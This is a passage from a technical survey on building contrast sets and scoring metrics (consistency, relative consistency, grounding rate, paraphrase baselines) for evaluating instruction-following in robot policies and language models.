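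Changing an instruction can change the correct behaviour without changing where the objects should end up. *RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has eight simulated tasks, with six to twelve instructions for each starting state. Some of these instructions differ only in the order in which the robot should operate buttons, or in its route around a divider. A check of the final scene would pass a robot that still followed the original instruction, so *RoboInF*'s checking programs also read the arm's path, its contacts and the order of events from the simulator.

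### Scenes that allow several tasks

A ΔLB edit needs a scene in which the robot could do at least two things. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, state this condition formally. Let G be the set of goals that look plausible in a scene and that the robot can physically achieve, let ℓ be the instruction, and let g* be the goal it asks for. Then

|G| ≥ 2, g* ∈ G, and only g* matches ℓ.

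If G had only one member, the picture alone would give away the task.

At least one other object also has to fit the instruction except for the words being tested. The blue cup makes the table above a fair test of "red", because a policy that understands only "cup" could take either cup. If the sponge were the only other object, the policy could find the red cup without knowing what "red" means. Zhao and colleagues test attributes by placing the target with two objects of the same category that differ from it in colour, size, shape or material. To test spatial relations, they use two objects of the same category and a third object as the reference point, with only one of the two in the stated position, such as to the left of the third.

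Placing similar-looking objects in the scene also reveals when a policy understands only part of an instruction. Zhao and colleagues examined 18 trials in which the VLA π0.5 failed to reach the requested object. In 15 of them, the arm lifted another object that shared an obvious feature with the target. For example, when asked for a yellow lemon, the arm reached for a yellow lotion bottle. Without the bottle in the scene, a policy that responded only to "yellow" would have passed.

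Many existing scenes allow several tasks. Each of the ten scenes in LIBERO's Object suite contains six objects, but the benchmark's instruction for each scene names only one. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked for each object in turn while keeping the scene and the robot's starting position fixed, which gave them 60 cases. Fang and colleagues also wrote new instructions for LIBERO layouts, creating 50 tasks, including 15 with unfamiliar objects.

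The alternatives can also be different actions on one object. In RoboTwin-Instr, a benchmark described in *CogACT2* (2026), one scene holds a stapler and two other objects, and the instruction is either to press the stapler or to lift it. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) uses the same principle in physical scenes, where several objects are possible targets and only the instruction determines which one is correct.

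### Scene entropy

New instructions for an old scene make the test ambiguous, but the training data may still show only one task in that scene. Guo, Xie and colleagues wanted the training scenes to be ambiguous too, so that a policy had to use the instructions to learn the tasks. They call their measure of this ambiguity scene entropy.

Let T be the task in a training demonstration and S the description of its starting scene. S covers the objects, where they may stand and any visible state, such as whether a bowl is full, but leaves out the instruction and the goal. Scene entropy is the uncertainty about T that remains once S is known:

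H(T|S) = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t|s) log₂ p(t|s)

Here p(s) is the share of all demonstrations that start from scene s, and p(t|s) is the share of that scene's demonstrations that show task t. The result, in bits, is 0 if every scene has one task, 1 if every scene has two equally common tasks, and 4 if every scene has sixteen equally common tasks.

RoboFollow has 75 training tasks with 50 demonstrations each. They fall into six scene groups, with 16, 16, 16, 16, 7 and 4 tasks. Because every task has the same number of demonstrations, a group of K tasks contributes (K/75) × log₂ K:

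- The four groups of 16 contribute (64/75) × 4 = 3.413 bits.
- The group of 7 contributes (7/75) × 2.807 = 0.262 bits.
- The group of 4 contributes (4/75) × 2 = 0.107 bits.

The total is 3.78 bits, about the same uncertainty as choosing among 14 equally likely tasks. The four LIBERO suites average 0.88 bits, but nearly all of that comes from Goal, whose ten tasks all share one scene. Goal has 3.32 bits, Long has 0.2, and Spatial and Object have 0.

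The same grouping gives a rough ceiling for a policy that ignores instructions. At best it can learn one task per scene, assuming that doing one task doesn't also complete another. In RoboFollow's training scenes, that is 6 tasks out of 75, or 8%. On LIBERO, the ceiling is 100% for Spatial and Object, 10% for Goal and 90% for Long, which averages 75%. The 0.2 bits for Long come from two of its ten tasks sharing a scene. When Fang and colleagues removed the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 69.1% on LIBERO, close to that ceiling. π0.5 without instructions completed about 6% of the RoboFollow tests in the training layouts.

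A policy trained on someone else's data is most likely to ignore the instruction in scenes where that data has low scene entropy, so those scenes should get ΔLB edits first. But scene entropy relies on a written description of each scene, not on the pictures. If demonstrators tended to put the red cup slightly further forward when they were about to pick it up, and nobody recorded this, the measured entropy would be high even though the task could be predicted from the picture.

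### The RoboTwin-IF pipeline

To rule out hints of this kind, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, start both cases of a minimal pair from exactly the same scene. They used a simulator of a two-armed robot to build RoboTwin-IF, a large collection of such pairs for training and testing. Their pipeline checks for most of the things that can go wrong in a robot test case.

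Ji and colleagues first define six axes of variation, each of which is one way two instructions can differ. Three concern how the instruction identifies an object: by an attribute such as colour, by its position relative to another object, or by rank, such as "leftmost" or "largest". Two concern the goal, which can be a state, such as open or closed, or a final position, such as between two other objects. The sixth is which arm the robot should use.

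**Objects.** A solver then chooses all the objects for a scene together, because choosing them one at a time could add a second red mug when the instruction asks for "the red mug", or an object the gripper can't hold. The solver relies on descriptions that people have reviewed and on earlier simulated tests of which objects the robot can grasp and which rest stably in or on one another.

Another solver looks for positions where the objects do not overlap, the cameras can see them and the robot can reach them. For every goal in the scene, a motion planner must find a way to grasp and lift the object without a collision, using the arm that the goal requires. All goals share the same layout, so the robot cannot tell from the picture which instruction it will get.

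**Instructions and success checkers.** The pipeline generates an instruction for each goal from one of several templates. It discards the task unless the instruction's object description matches the recorded attributes of exactly one object in the scene. It also generates a success checker, a program that tests whether the robot has achieved the goal.

The next program breaks down both goals in a pair by axis and accepts the pair only if the goals differ on exactly one axis. For example, it accepts a pair that asks for the white shoe and then the brown shoe, but rejects one that asks for the white shoe with the left arm and then the brown shoe with the right arm, because an evaluator could not tell which change caused a failure. Goals that differ from one another along the same axis form a contrast set. Most sets have two members, and a few have three or four. Any member can serve as the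 original case.

**Physical validation.** Finally, a scripted control program attempts each task in the simulator with three random seeds. Before each attempt, every object the instruction mentions must cover at least 60 pixels in the robot's head-camera view. If the instruction distinguishes objects by position, they must also be at least 8 pixels apart. After each attempt, the pipeline runs the checkers for all goals in the scene. The attempt counts only if the checker for the instructed goal passes and all the others fail. Objects the goal doesn't mention may move by at most 4 mm. Ji and colleagues accept a task if at least two of the three attempts count.

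The table shows what was left after each step.

| Step | What remained | What the step removed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing objects | 47,269 combinations of objects | Most of 92 million possible combinations, by sampling |
| Solving layouts | 27,132 combinations, with three layouts each | 43% of the combinations |
| Writing instructions and checkers | 208,155 tasks | 1,056 tasks with ambiguous descriptions |
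| One-axis test | 157,668 valid pairs, forming 135,081 contrast sets | 960 pairs |
| Physical validation | 68,214 accepted tasks | About two thirds of the tasks |

Nearly all the discarded cases failed because of geometry or physics. The checks on wording removed less than 1% of cases, partly because the solver had already avoided most ambiguous combinations. A possible task could still fail physical validation if the object was hard to see or the movement was too difficult for the scripted program.

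The 135,081 contrast sets were counted before physical validation, and 68,214 is a count of single tasks, so neither figure is the number of complete sets ready for use. If a third of the tasks pass validation and failures within a pair are unrelated, both tasks pass in only about one pair in nine. The true share is probably higher because both tasks share a scene, but an evaluator should count the complete sets after validation.

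Guo, Huang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by keeping a scene only if their expert program completes every instruction for it. This left 566 of 1,006 scenes. They kept 89% of the scenes for sorting blocks in order but only 22% of those for placing a bottle. The number of instructions per scene does not explain the difference, because placing a bottle and shaking a bottle both have eight, and they kept 84% of the shaking scenes. A rule like this gives complete sets, but it favours scenes that are easy for the expert, so the finished test may be easier than the original scenes.

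For their own evaluation, Ji and colleagues selected 50 scenes with two instructions each and inspected every scene and its videos by hand. Even after the automatic checks, they removed scenes with visually ambiguous descriptions or doubtful outcomes. They kept some awkward sentences from the templates, such as "Lift the farthest to the robot phone from the table." Both instructions in that pair are equally awkward, so comparing them is fair, but a policy might do better on both if a person had written them. Anwar and colleagues also warn that edited instructions can become less like what people would naturally ask.

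### Faults in robot test cases

Like language test cases, robot test cases can have wrong answers or ambiguous wording. They can also have several faults caused by the arm, the camera or the table.

| Fault | How it shows | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| The arm can't reach or grasp the target | Policies go for the correct object, but none complete the task | Have an expert program or a human operator do the task |
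| The description fits two objects | Policies divide between the two objects, and one choice counts as wrong | Compare the description with every object, as seen from the robot's camera |
| The layout hints at the goal | A policy without instructions does better than the scene should allow | Use the same layout for every instruction in the set |
| The instruction asks for an untrained movement | The policy goes for the correct object but handles it badly, though it manages trained movements on that object | Compare the movement with the training demonstrations |
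| The starting scene already meets the goal | The policy passes without moving | Run the success checker before the trial |
| The old behaviour also meets the new goal | A recording of the original behaviour passes the edited case | Run every goal's checker on every expert attempt |

A target can be within reach and still be impossible to pick up. Zhao and colleagues ran 100 trial grasps on each object in their library, varying its position and orientation, and reviewed or excluded objects with low success rates. They also compared each object's size with the normal size for its category. Success rates can miss sizing errors, because a robot may easily lift a mug twice the size of a real one. Even with these precautions, only about 70% of the demonstrations they generated met all the conditions for success.

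Reach also depends on which arm the robot uses. On a two-armed robot, an edit that moves the target from left to right may require the other arm. If the instruction doesn't say which arm to use, a failure could mean that the policy misunderstood the instruction or that it chose the wrong arm. In RoboFollow, the instruction names the arm when the choice matters.

Descriptions that seem clear to the writer may be unclear from the robot's position. If the writer stands opposite the robot, "the cup on the left" refers to a different cup for each of them. Zhao and colleagues define all spatial relations from the robot's perspective. The camera view also matters, because two phones at clearly different distances from the robot may look almost equally far away in its image.

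Layout hints are a problem even in a large, varied dataset. A policy could score well by always reaching for the leftmost object if that were usually the target. Ji and colleagues checked their dataset for such patterns and found that neither the leftmost nor the rightmost position accounted for more than 43% of the goals. A 43% share is still high enough to inflate an average success rate. It can't inflate consistency if the instructions in a set share one layout and ask for different objects, because the leftmost object is correct for at most one of them.

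When an edit changes the correct behaviour, the hardest fault to avoid is requiring a movement the robot hasn't been trained to make. If the training data only shows a robot picking up a cup, and the edited instruction tells it to pour from the cup, a failure would probably reflect a missing skill. Guo, Xie and colleagues avoid this by making most of their scene edits swaps, such as exchanging a red ball and a green ball, so that the objects stay in places where the arm worked during training. In one example, the instruction asks for the block to the right of the red ball. The swap changes which block is correct, but the training data includes the movement needed to pick up the new one. If the policy still picks up the old block, lack of practice is unlikely to be the reason.

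RoboFollow's instruction edits recombine familiar words. Training might include "the block to the right of the red ball" and mention the red cylinder elsewhere, and the test instruction could then be to find "the block to the left of the red cylinder". In the default layout, both phrases refer to the same block, so the edit preserves the answer even though changing "right" to "left" makes it look like an answer-changing edit. In other RoboFollow scenes, a changed condition sends the robot to a different object. An evaluator therefore has to classify each edit by what the robot should now do, not by which words changed.

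### Repeating the starting state

In simulation, an evaluator can restore the starting state exactly. Trials for both instructions in a RoboTwin-IF pair start from bit-identical states, and the cases in each RoboTwin-Instr group have pixel-identical first images. When Guo, Huang and colleagues vary textures and lighting, they use the same appearance for every instruction in a scene. Any systematic difference in behaviour must then come from the instruction. Some policies choose their movements partly at random, so one trial per instruction is not enough. Ji and colleagues ran each instruction with ten random seeds, using the same ten for both instructions in a pair.

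On a real table, someone has to put the objects back by hand. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) lay a reference photo over the live camera picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. They describe the resulting starting state as "largely fixed" across models, and found that results were more stable with this method than when an experienced tester prepared the scene without it. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) provides 90 reference photos for its ten tasks so that other laboratories can rebuild the same scenes.

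Testers can still make mistakes when matching a scene to a photo. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports three typical errors with a similar overlay: testers put objects in the wrong place, used similar but incorrect objects, or forgot some of them. The incorrect objects were usually ones that the robot was not supposed to touch in that trial. Such a mistake might not matter much in an ordinary test, but a wrong or missing object can spoil the comparison in a contrast set, where the object to ignore under one instruction is often the target under the next.

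Object placement varies slightly between trials even when the tester makes no mistakes. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) shifted simulated objects by up to 1 cm between trials and found that real placements varied more than that. It therefore matched real and simulated results by test condition rather than by individual trial.

The same caution applies when comparing two instructions on a real table. Fang and colleagues gave each physical scene three possible tasks, moved the objects at random between trials and ran ten trials per instruction. With this design, testers can compare average success between instructions, but a single failed trial may be due to an awkward placement. Alternating the instructions also helps. If a tester runs all the trials for one instruction first, a camera that slips halfway through the day will mainly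 affect the trials for the other instruction.

How precisely objects must be placed depends on the edit. A one-centimetre error hardly affects a choice between a red cup and a blue one at opposite ends of a table. But it could change the correct answer when the instruction asks for the nearer of two cups almost equally far away, so an evaluator should either test such close cases in simulation or make the difference in distance larger.

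## Scoring a contrast set and the controls it needs

The simplest score for a contrast set is the drop in accuracy between the original cases and their edited versions:

drop = accuracy on originals − accuracy on edited cases

This compares two averages, so it does not show whether the model got both versions of the same case right. Consistency does:

consistency = number of sets with every case correct ÷ number of sets

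Suppose an evaluator has 100 pairs, and the model gets 90 originals and 70 edited cases right. The drop is 20 points. Consistency can be at most 70%, which happens if the model also got the original right for each of the 70 correct edits. It is lowest if the 10 wrong originals and the 30 wrong edits all fall in different pairs. That spoils 40 pairs and leaves 60%. For an accuracy of p on the originals and q on the edits, the limits are

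max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ consistency ≤ min(p, q).

If the errors on the two versions were unrelated, consistency would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. A figure close to 60% is a warning sign because it means the model tends to get the edit right when it gets the original wrong, which is what happens on yes-or-no questions when a model ignores the edit.

The two accuracies should be reported separately. In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) work out the limits on consistency from the total number of correct answers. Here that total is 160 out of 200. With that total alone, consistency could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

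Another example is a robot policy that always does the first of two possible tasks in a scene, whatever the instruction. If it completes that task every time, it succeeds in 50% of trials, but its consistency is 0% because it fails one instruction in every pair. The drop is less dependable here because, unlike consistency, it depends on which task the evaluator treats as the original case. It is 100 points if the original is always the first task, and zero if each task is the original in half of the scenes.

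A policy that ignores the instruction and picks one of the two tasks at random also succeeds in 50% of trials. But it gets both instructions right in a quarter of the pairs, so a policy can reach 25% consistency without using language.

### Larger sets and unreliable execution

Consistency falls as sets get larger, and it falls faster if the robot is clumsy. Suppose a robot understands every instruction but completes only 80% of its trials, and its failures are independent. It then completes both tasks in a pair 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and all the tasks in a set of five 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates.

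| Success rate per trial | Sets of two | Sets of three | Sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% |

Comparing consistency between tests with different set sizes is therefore misleading. Johnson and Marasović recommend pairs, in which one case has the feature under test and the other lacks it. An evaluator who already has larger sets can pair each original with each of its edits and report one consistency score per type of edit.

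Running each instruction several times reduces the noise. For example, an evaluator could run each one ten times and count it as passed if at least six runs succeed. The 80% robot would then pass about 97% of instructions and 94% of pairs. This rule hides the robot's failure on one trial in five, so the evaluator should also report the plain success rate. The evaluator should choose the threshold before running any trials.

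Even on pairs, consistency doesn't show whether a robot is clumsy or fails to follow instructions. The robot above (robot A) and a second robot, robot B, both have a consistency of 64%. Robot B completes every task it starts, but in 36% of the scenes it does the same task whichever instruction it gets. It succeeds in half of its trials in those scenes and all of its trials elsewhere, so its average success rate is 82%, almost the same as robot A's 80%.

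### Relative consistency

A more accurate model usually has higher consistency because it gets more cases right. Johnson and Marasović therefore measure whether a model is more consistent than its accuracy would predict. Their measure, relative consistency, compares the model's consistency with the consistency of every possible way of distributing the same number of correct answers over the same pairs.

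Let n be the number of pairs, a the number of correct answers out of 2n, and c the number of pairs with both answers correct. There are

M(a) = C(2n, a)

ways to place a correct answers among 2n cases, where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. The number of these placements that complete exactly c pairs is

m(c, a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c).

The first factor chooses the complete pairs. The second chooses which of the other pairs get one correct answer each, and the third allows for that answer being either the original or the edit. Relative consistency is the share of all placements that complete c pairs or fewer:

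RC(c, a) = [sum of m(k, a) for every possible k ≤ c] ÷ M(a).

Six correct answers can be distributed across five pairs in 210 ways. Of these, 80 complete one pair, 120 complete two and 10 complete three. A model with two complete pairs therefore has a relative consistency of 200 ÷ 210, or 95%, and a model with only one has 80 ÷ 210, or 38%.

Relative consistency can favor a model that has lower accuracy and consistency. In Johnson and Marasović's example with 100 pairs, the first model has 65% accuracy and 45% consistency, and the second has 75% and 55%. But the first model's relative consistency is 93.0%, while the second's is 37.1%. If correct answers were distributed at random, the first model would get about 42 complete pairs and the second about 56, so the first is slightly above chance and the second slightly below. Johnson and Marasović would still choose the second model for practical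 use. They suggest using relative consistency to compare which training methods make a model more inclined to get both versions right.

The reversal depends on very few pairs. The first model has about three more complete pairs than expected by chance, and the second has about one fewer than expected. Relative consistency is a percentile, so it does not measure the size of a difference. With many pairs, even a small difference can bring it to its maximum. Johnson and Marasović calculated it for three ways of training a model on 844 pairs from ROPES, the benchmark on applying cause and effect to new situations. Consistency ranged from 52.1% to 64.7%, but relative consistency was 100.0% for all three.

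Low relative consistency is more informative than high relative consistency. In Gardner and colleagues' results, the parser and the ROPES model had nearly the same consistency, 17.3% and 17.6%, but relative consistency was close to 0% for the parser and 97.8% for the ROPES model. If the parser's correct answers were distributed at random, it would get both items right in about 31% of the pairs. Its actual 17.3% is far lower, which fits a parser that makes little use of the edited words.

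A high value may only reflect that some passages are easier than others. A model is likely to answer both questions about an easy passage correctly, and this alone raises consistency above chance. The formula assumes that all cases are equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is untrue.

They also give formulas for larger sets but advise against using them in most cases, because a model that handles two members of a set well can get a high value for the whole set. For most evaluations, it is enough to report consistency next to the product of the two accuracies (63% in the first example).

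### Choosing the target and carrying out the task

An evaluator can easily tell robots A and B apart by recording which object each one reaches for. Fang and colleagues measure this with the grounding rate, the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot then completes the task.

They also count how often the robot instead does the old task, the one it learned for that scene in training. One version of this count includes every trial in which the gripper touches the old task's object, and the other includes only trials in which the robot completes the old task.

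| Score | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 82% |
| Consistency | 64% | 64% |
| Grounding rate | 100% | 82% |
| Pairs with the correct object both times | 100% | 64% |
| Trials in which it does the scene's other task | 0% | 18% |

The table assumes that the two tasks involve different objects and that robot A fails only after touching the correct one. The fourth row also shows consistency, but calculated from the objects the robot chose instead of the tasks it completed. An evaluator mainly interested in language should report this version too, because clumsy handling affects it much less.

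The old-task count helps to explain a low success rate. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object, success fell to nearly zero, and recordings showed that the policies still tended to carry out the original task. The success rate alone could not distinguish this from confusion or an inability to grasp the new object. Counting such trials lets others compare how often this happens.

A single trial can count towards both the grounding rate and the old-task rate. In one of Fang and colleagues' suites, the VLA π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials and the old task's object in 37.1%. These add up to 108%, so the model must have touched both in at least 8% of trials. Recording which object the gripper touched first would make the categories exclusive. Trials in which the arm goes to neither object should have their own category, such as when it reaches for the place where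 the requested object stood during training.

Checking which object a robot touches is not enough to score instructions about routes, order or conditions. For RoboFollow, Guo and colleagues divide each task into up to three stages and give two scores. The intent score measures whether the policy attempts the right thing at each stage, such as going for the correct object, passing the correct waypoint or taking the correct branch of an "if" instruction. The execution score measures whether it physically completes each stage. A robot that reaches for the correct block but knocks it over can still earn credit for intent.

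A finishing stage makes up 20% of the score. A robot loses credit there if it goes on to do something the instruction did not ask for, such as starting a more familiar task after completing the requested one.

These scores give partial credit, so an average intent score of 50% might mean that the policy fully understood half of the instructions or half-understood all of them. To calculate consistency, the evaluator needs a yes-or-no result for each trial. RoboFollow's completion rate uses one, but it combines intent with execution. A trial that only involves picking something up counts as complete when both scores reach 0.8. Applying a similar threshold to the intent score alone would let the evaluator calculate consistency for understanding.

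### The paraphrase baseline

A score on edited cases also needs a baseline, because models sometimes change their answers after edits that should not matter. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how easily this can mislead. They took 919 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical benchmark, leaving out questions where the patient's gender was medically relevant, and swapped every gendered term, so that "he" became "she" and "male" became "female". The swaps did not change the correct answers.

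When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in a set of questions, an eight-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and reworded part of the question instead, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% figure alone doesn't show a serious gender bias.

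A larger model with 70 billion parameters changed its answer on 7.4% of questions after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.038) but small, at about 13 questions out of 919. The smaller model would seem twice as sensitive to gender as the larger one if the rewording baseline were left out, but when it is included, only the larger model shows an effect beyond general sensitivity to wording.

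Changing a patient's gender in a text also changes the words, so the edit has one effect from the new meaning and another from the new wording. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning gives an estimate of the wording effect.

That estimate is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the edit does. To test this, Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reword medical cases to different degrees, changing 5% to 60% of the tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads). They asked the model Llama 3.1 8B whether the patient could manage at home. It changed its answer in 6% of cases after the lightest rewording and in 14% after the heaviest.

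Their procedure for matching the size is as follows:

1. Count the token changes that turn the original into the edited version, and divide by the length of the original.
2. Ask a language model for a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens, to within half a percentage point.
3. If it misses, report the measured share back to it and ask again, up to 50 times.
4. If no attempt is close enough, use the closest one that does not exceed the target.

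In one case, a 28-year-old woman asks about pain in her arms when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

The comparison is then made case by case. Let d measure how far the model's answer moves between two versions of a case. For case i,

Δᵢ = d(original, edited) − d(original, paraphrase),

and the test is whether the average of Δᵢ is above zero. The simplest d is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it does not. When the model's answer probabilities are available, Yang and colleagues prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It registers a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, which a count of changed answers would miss. In their simulations it was far better at detecting moderate effects.

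### How many effects survive

Yang and colleagues applied this baseline to MedPerturb, a set of medical cases. The MedPerturb paper had concluded that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence doctors. Yang and colleagues used 100 cases and asked three yes-or-no questions about each: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as laboratory tests. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. Combining the four edits and three questions with two Llama models and five measures of change gave 120 tests.

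After correction for the number of tests, only five of the 120 effects were significantly larger than the effect of a matched paraphrase. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model. The 120 effects come from applying five measures to the same answers, so it is more natural to count the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Two of these had at least one effect significantly larger than the paraphrase's.

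Even these two are slightly doubtful. The colourful edits were often so extensive that GPT-5.2 could not write a paraphrase that changed as many tokens, which makes the edits look more powerful by comparison. The shortfall was small in most cases, however, and Yang and colleagues do not expect it to explain the effect.

A baseline this strict might hide real effects, so they tested it with an edit that had to change the correct answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, far above the baseline. They also asked the same question after making patients one year older, which should not affect the answer. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046). Any evaluation can include both kinds of check with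 little extra work.

The number of changed answers doesn't show whether they changed in the same direction. If a gender swap and a paraphrase each changed 15% of diagnoses, the paraphrase might change them in all directions while the swap consistently made them milder for women. Yang and colleagues tested for a consistent direction in a different task, in which two Qwen3 models decided from a biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. This rarely changed the answer because the models were usually so certain, and in the larger model the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. An evaluator who suspects a bias in one direction should therefore test for a shift in that direction.

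The results on the medical cases do not prove that gender has no effect, because a test with 100 cases could easily miss a small one. One of the questions was nearly useless for counting changed answers, since the smaller model answered "yes" to 99% of the original cases. Some paraphrases may also have altered the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too high. Yang and colleagues conclude only that most of the effects are indistinguishable from those of rewording. The probability-based measures cannot be used with some commercial models, including Claude, because users cannot get the probabilities these measures require.

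### Using the baseline in a contrast set

The gender swap is an answer-preserving edit, so every changed answer is a fault, though its cause still has to be determined. The paraphrase baseline also helps interpret results on answer-changing edits. If accuracy is 90% on the originals, 85% on paraphrases and 70% on answer-changing edits of the same size, about 5 of the 20 points lost may be due to rewording alone.

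Sensitivity to wording can also raise a score. A model could answer every original yes-or-no question correctly and ignore what the edits mean, but change 14% of its answers after any rewording. Its consistency on answer-changing edits would be 14% instead of zero, because every changed answer would happen to be correct. Matched paraphrases would reveal this, because the model would get 14% of them wrong.

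For a robot instruction, a paraphrase that matches the size of the edit usually changes a single word. If the edit turns "Put the red cup on the plate" into "Put the blue cup on the plate", a suitable paraphrase is "Set the red cup on the plate".

### Repeated runs of the unedited case

Running the unedited case several times measures how much a model's answers vary by chance. If an edit changes the answers by no more than that, chance is enough to explain the change.

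Yang and colleagues ran each version of the MedPerturb cases ten times. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the same version did. But 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when the edit was compared with a matched paraphrase, including two in which swapping the patient's gender had appeared to affect the larger model. Repeated runs are therefore needed to control for random variation, but they can't replace the paraphrases.

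In robot tests, repeated runs show how consistent a robot could be if it understood every instruction. The evaluator runs the original instruction twice from the same starting state and counts how often both trials succeed. Robot A would succeed both times in 64% of scenes, which equals its consistency on contrast sets, so the edits don't lower its consistency. Robot B would succeed both times in 82% of scenes if either of a scene's two tasks is equally likely to be the original, well above its consistency of 64%. The evaluator should also run the edited instruction twice, since that task may be harder to carry out.

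### Trials with an empty instruction

Testing a policy with an empty instruction shows how much it can achieve from the scene alone. On RoboFollow, π0.5 had an average completion rate of 5.2% without instructions and 47.3% with them, so most of its successes there depended on the instruction.

These trials also show the policy's default behaviour. Fang and colleagues plotted where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials of the same scene. With no instruction, most grasps were around the object from the training task. When they asked for a different object, some grasps moved to it but others stayed around the old one, so the default still influenced where the policy grasped.

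Failures under an empty instruction are harder to interpret. The policy may depend on the words, or it may behave erratically because it never received an empty instruction in training. A separate policy trained on images alone, like the one in *LangForce*, avoids this problem but requires another training run.

Evaluators also need to record exactly what the policy received. Fang and colleagues and Fei and colleagues both removed the instructions from OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO, but got different results. Fei and colleagues report a significant loss only on the Long suite, whereas Fang and colleagues found 85.0% success on Long and the large loss on Goal. The two studies may disagree because they blanked the instruction in different ways or used different versions of the model.

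### Edits that change too much

When an edit changes two things of interest at once, comparing its score with a baseline does not show which change was responsible. Fei and colleagues' layout edits in LIBERO-Plus added distracting objects, moved the target, or did both. When they separated the two changes, π0's performance fell little with the added objects but much more when the target moved.

LIBERO-Plus also has a less visible fault of this kind. Besides rewording instructions, it varies the layout, camera, lighting, background, image noise and the robot's starting pose. These six kinds of edit should leave the instruction unchanged, but *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's official instructions for these edits end with a tag, such as "table 1". A policy tested on a new background may therefore also receive an instruction it has never seen. If it fails,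 the cause could be the background or the tag.

The tag seems to do little harm to the performance of Yin and colleagues' own policy. They gave it the instructions unchanged, including the tags, and the policy succeeded in 96.8% of trials with new backgrounds and 96.4% with new lighting, compared with 97.5% on standard LIBERO. The policy is sensitive to wording, since its success rate fell to 68.6% when the instructions were rewritten.

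Other policies might react differently. Base OpenVLA, which Li and colleagues found very sensitive to rewording, fell from 76.5% to 4.4% under new lighting in Fei and colleagues' tests. If those tests used the tagged instructions, the tag may have caused some of that loss. The tags could also distort the comparison between kinds of edit. Fei and colleagues found that rewording caused the second-smallest average loss of the seven kinds of edit, but the tags may have changed the wording in the other six too.

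Testing the original scene with the tagged instruction, and the edited scene with the original instruction, would show whether the tag or the scene edit caused the difference in results. Before running any trials, an evaluator can catch unintended changes like this tag by printing the exact instruction the policy will receive for each case and comparing it with the original.

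## What contrast sets cost and how many edits to make per case

For a language model, most of the work of making a contrast set is writing the edits, which takes a person a few minutes each. For a robot, preparing the scene for the next trial (the reset cost) usually takes more work than writing the edits. Once an evaluator has arranged a room or a table, changing a word or moving one object is much quicker than building another scene. Anwar and colleagues therefore tested whether contrast sets could save work as well as reveal faults, in one experiment in simulation and one on a physical robot.

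### Pushing blocks in simulation

The simulated experiment used 250 original cases from the five task categories of Language-Table and was run with three random seeds. It included two types of edit to the instruction (swapping block names or reversing directions) and two to the scene (moving one block or the other).

They scored the trials by success weighted by path length (SPL), which gives less credit for a roundabout route:

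SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ ÷ max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of trials, and Sᵢ is 1 if trial i succeeds and 0 if it fails. A planner computes ℓᵢ, the length of the best route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the robot took. If the robot succeeds but takes a route twice as long as the best one, the trial scores 0.5.

They measured reset effort by how far objects had to move between trials. Running the 250 originals in random order required 281 metres of movement, or 1.1 metres per trial. With the same total movement, they could run about 400 trials using only the instruction edits, or about 380 using all four types of edit. Their appendix describes the gain from mixing instruction and scene edits as "nearly double", but 380 is about one and a half times 250.

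The figure for instruction edits is surprisingly low, given that changing a word moves no blocks. If neither instruction edit had required moving blocks, 281 metres would have been enough for all 250 originals and 500 edits. Perhaps the arm sometimes left the blocks in positions that made the edited instruction impossible, so they had to be moved anyway. An evaluator should measure how much movement a few instruction edits require before assuming that they require none.

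Anwar and colleagues then checked how well each contrast set estimated the average SPL of the 250 originals. The instruction edits underestimated it, the scene edits overestimated it, and using all four types came closest. The policy's clearest weakness was reversed direction words, where its SPL was well below average. It performed well when the two block names were swapped or the block to be pushed started elsewhere.

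They also tried a method that some experimenters use in practice, which takes new instructions from the test set and keeps the same scene until the planner finds an instruction impossible. This cost far less than any contrast set but gave a worse estimate of the SPL than all of them.

### Moving furniture for a physical robot

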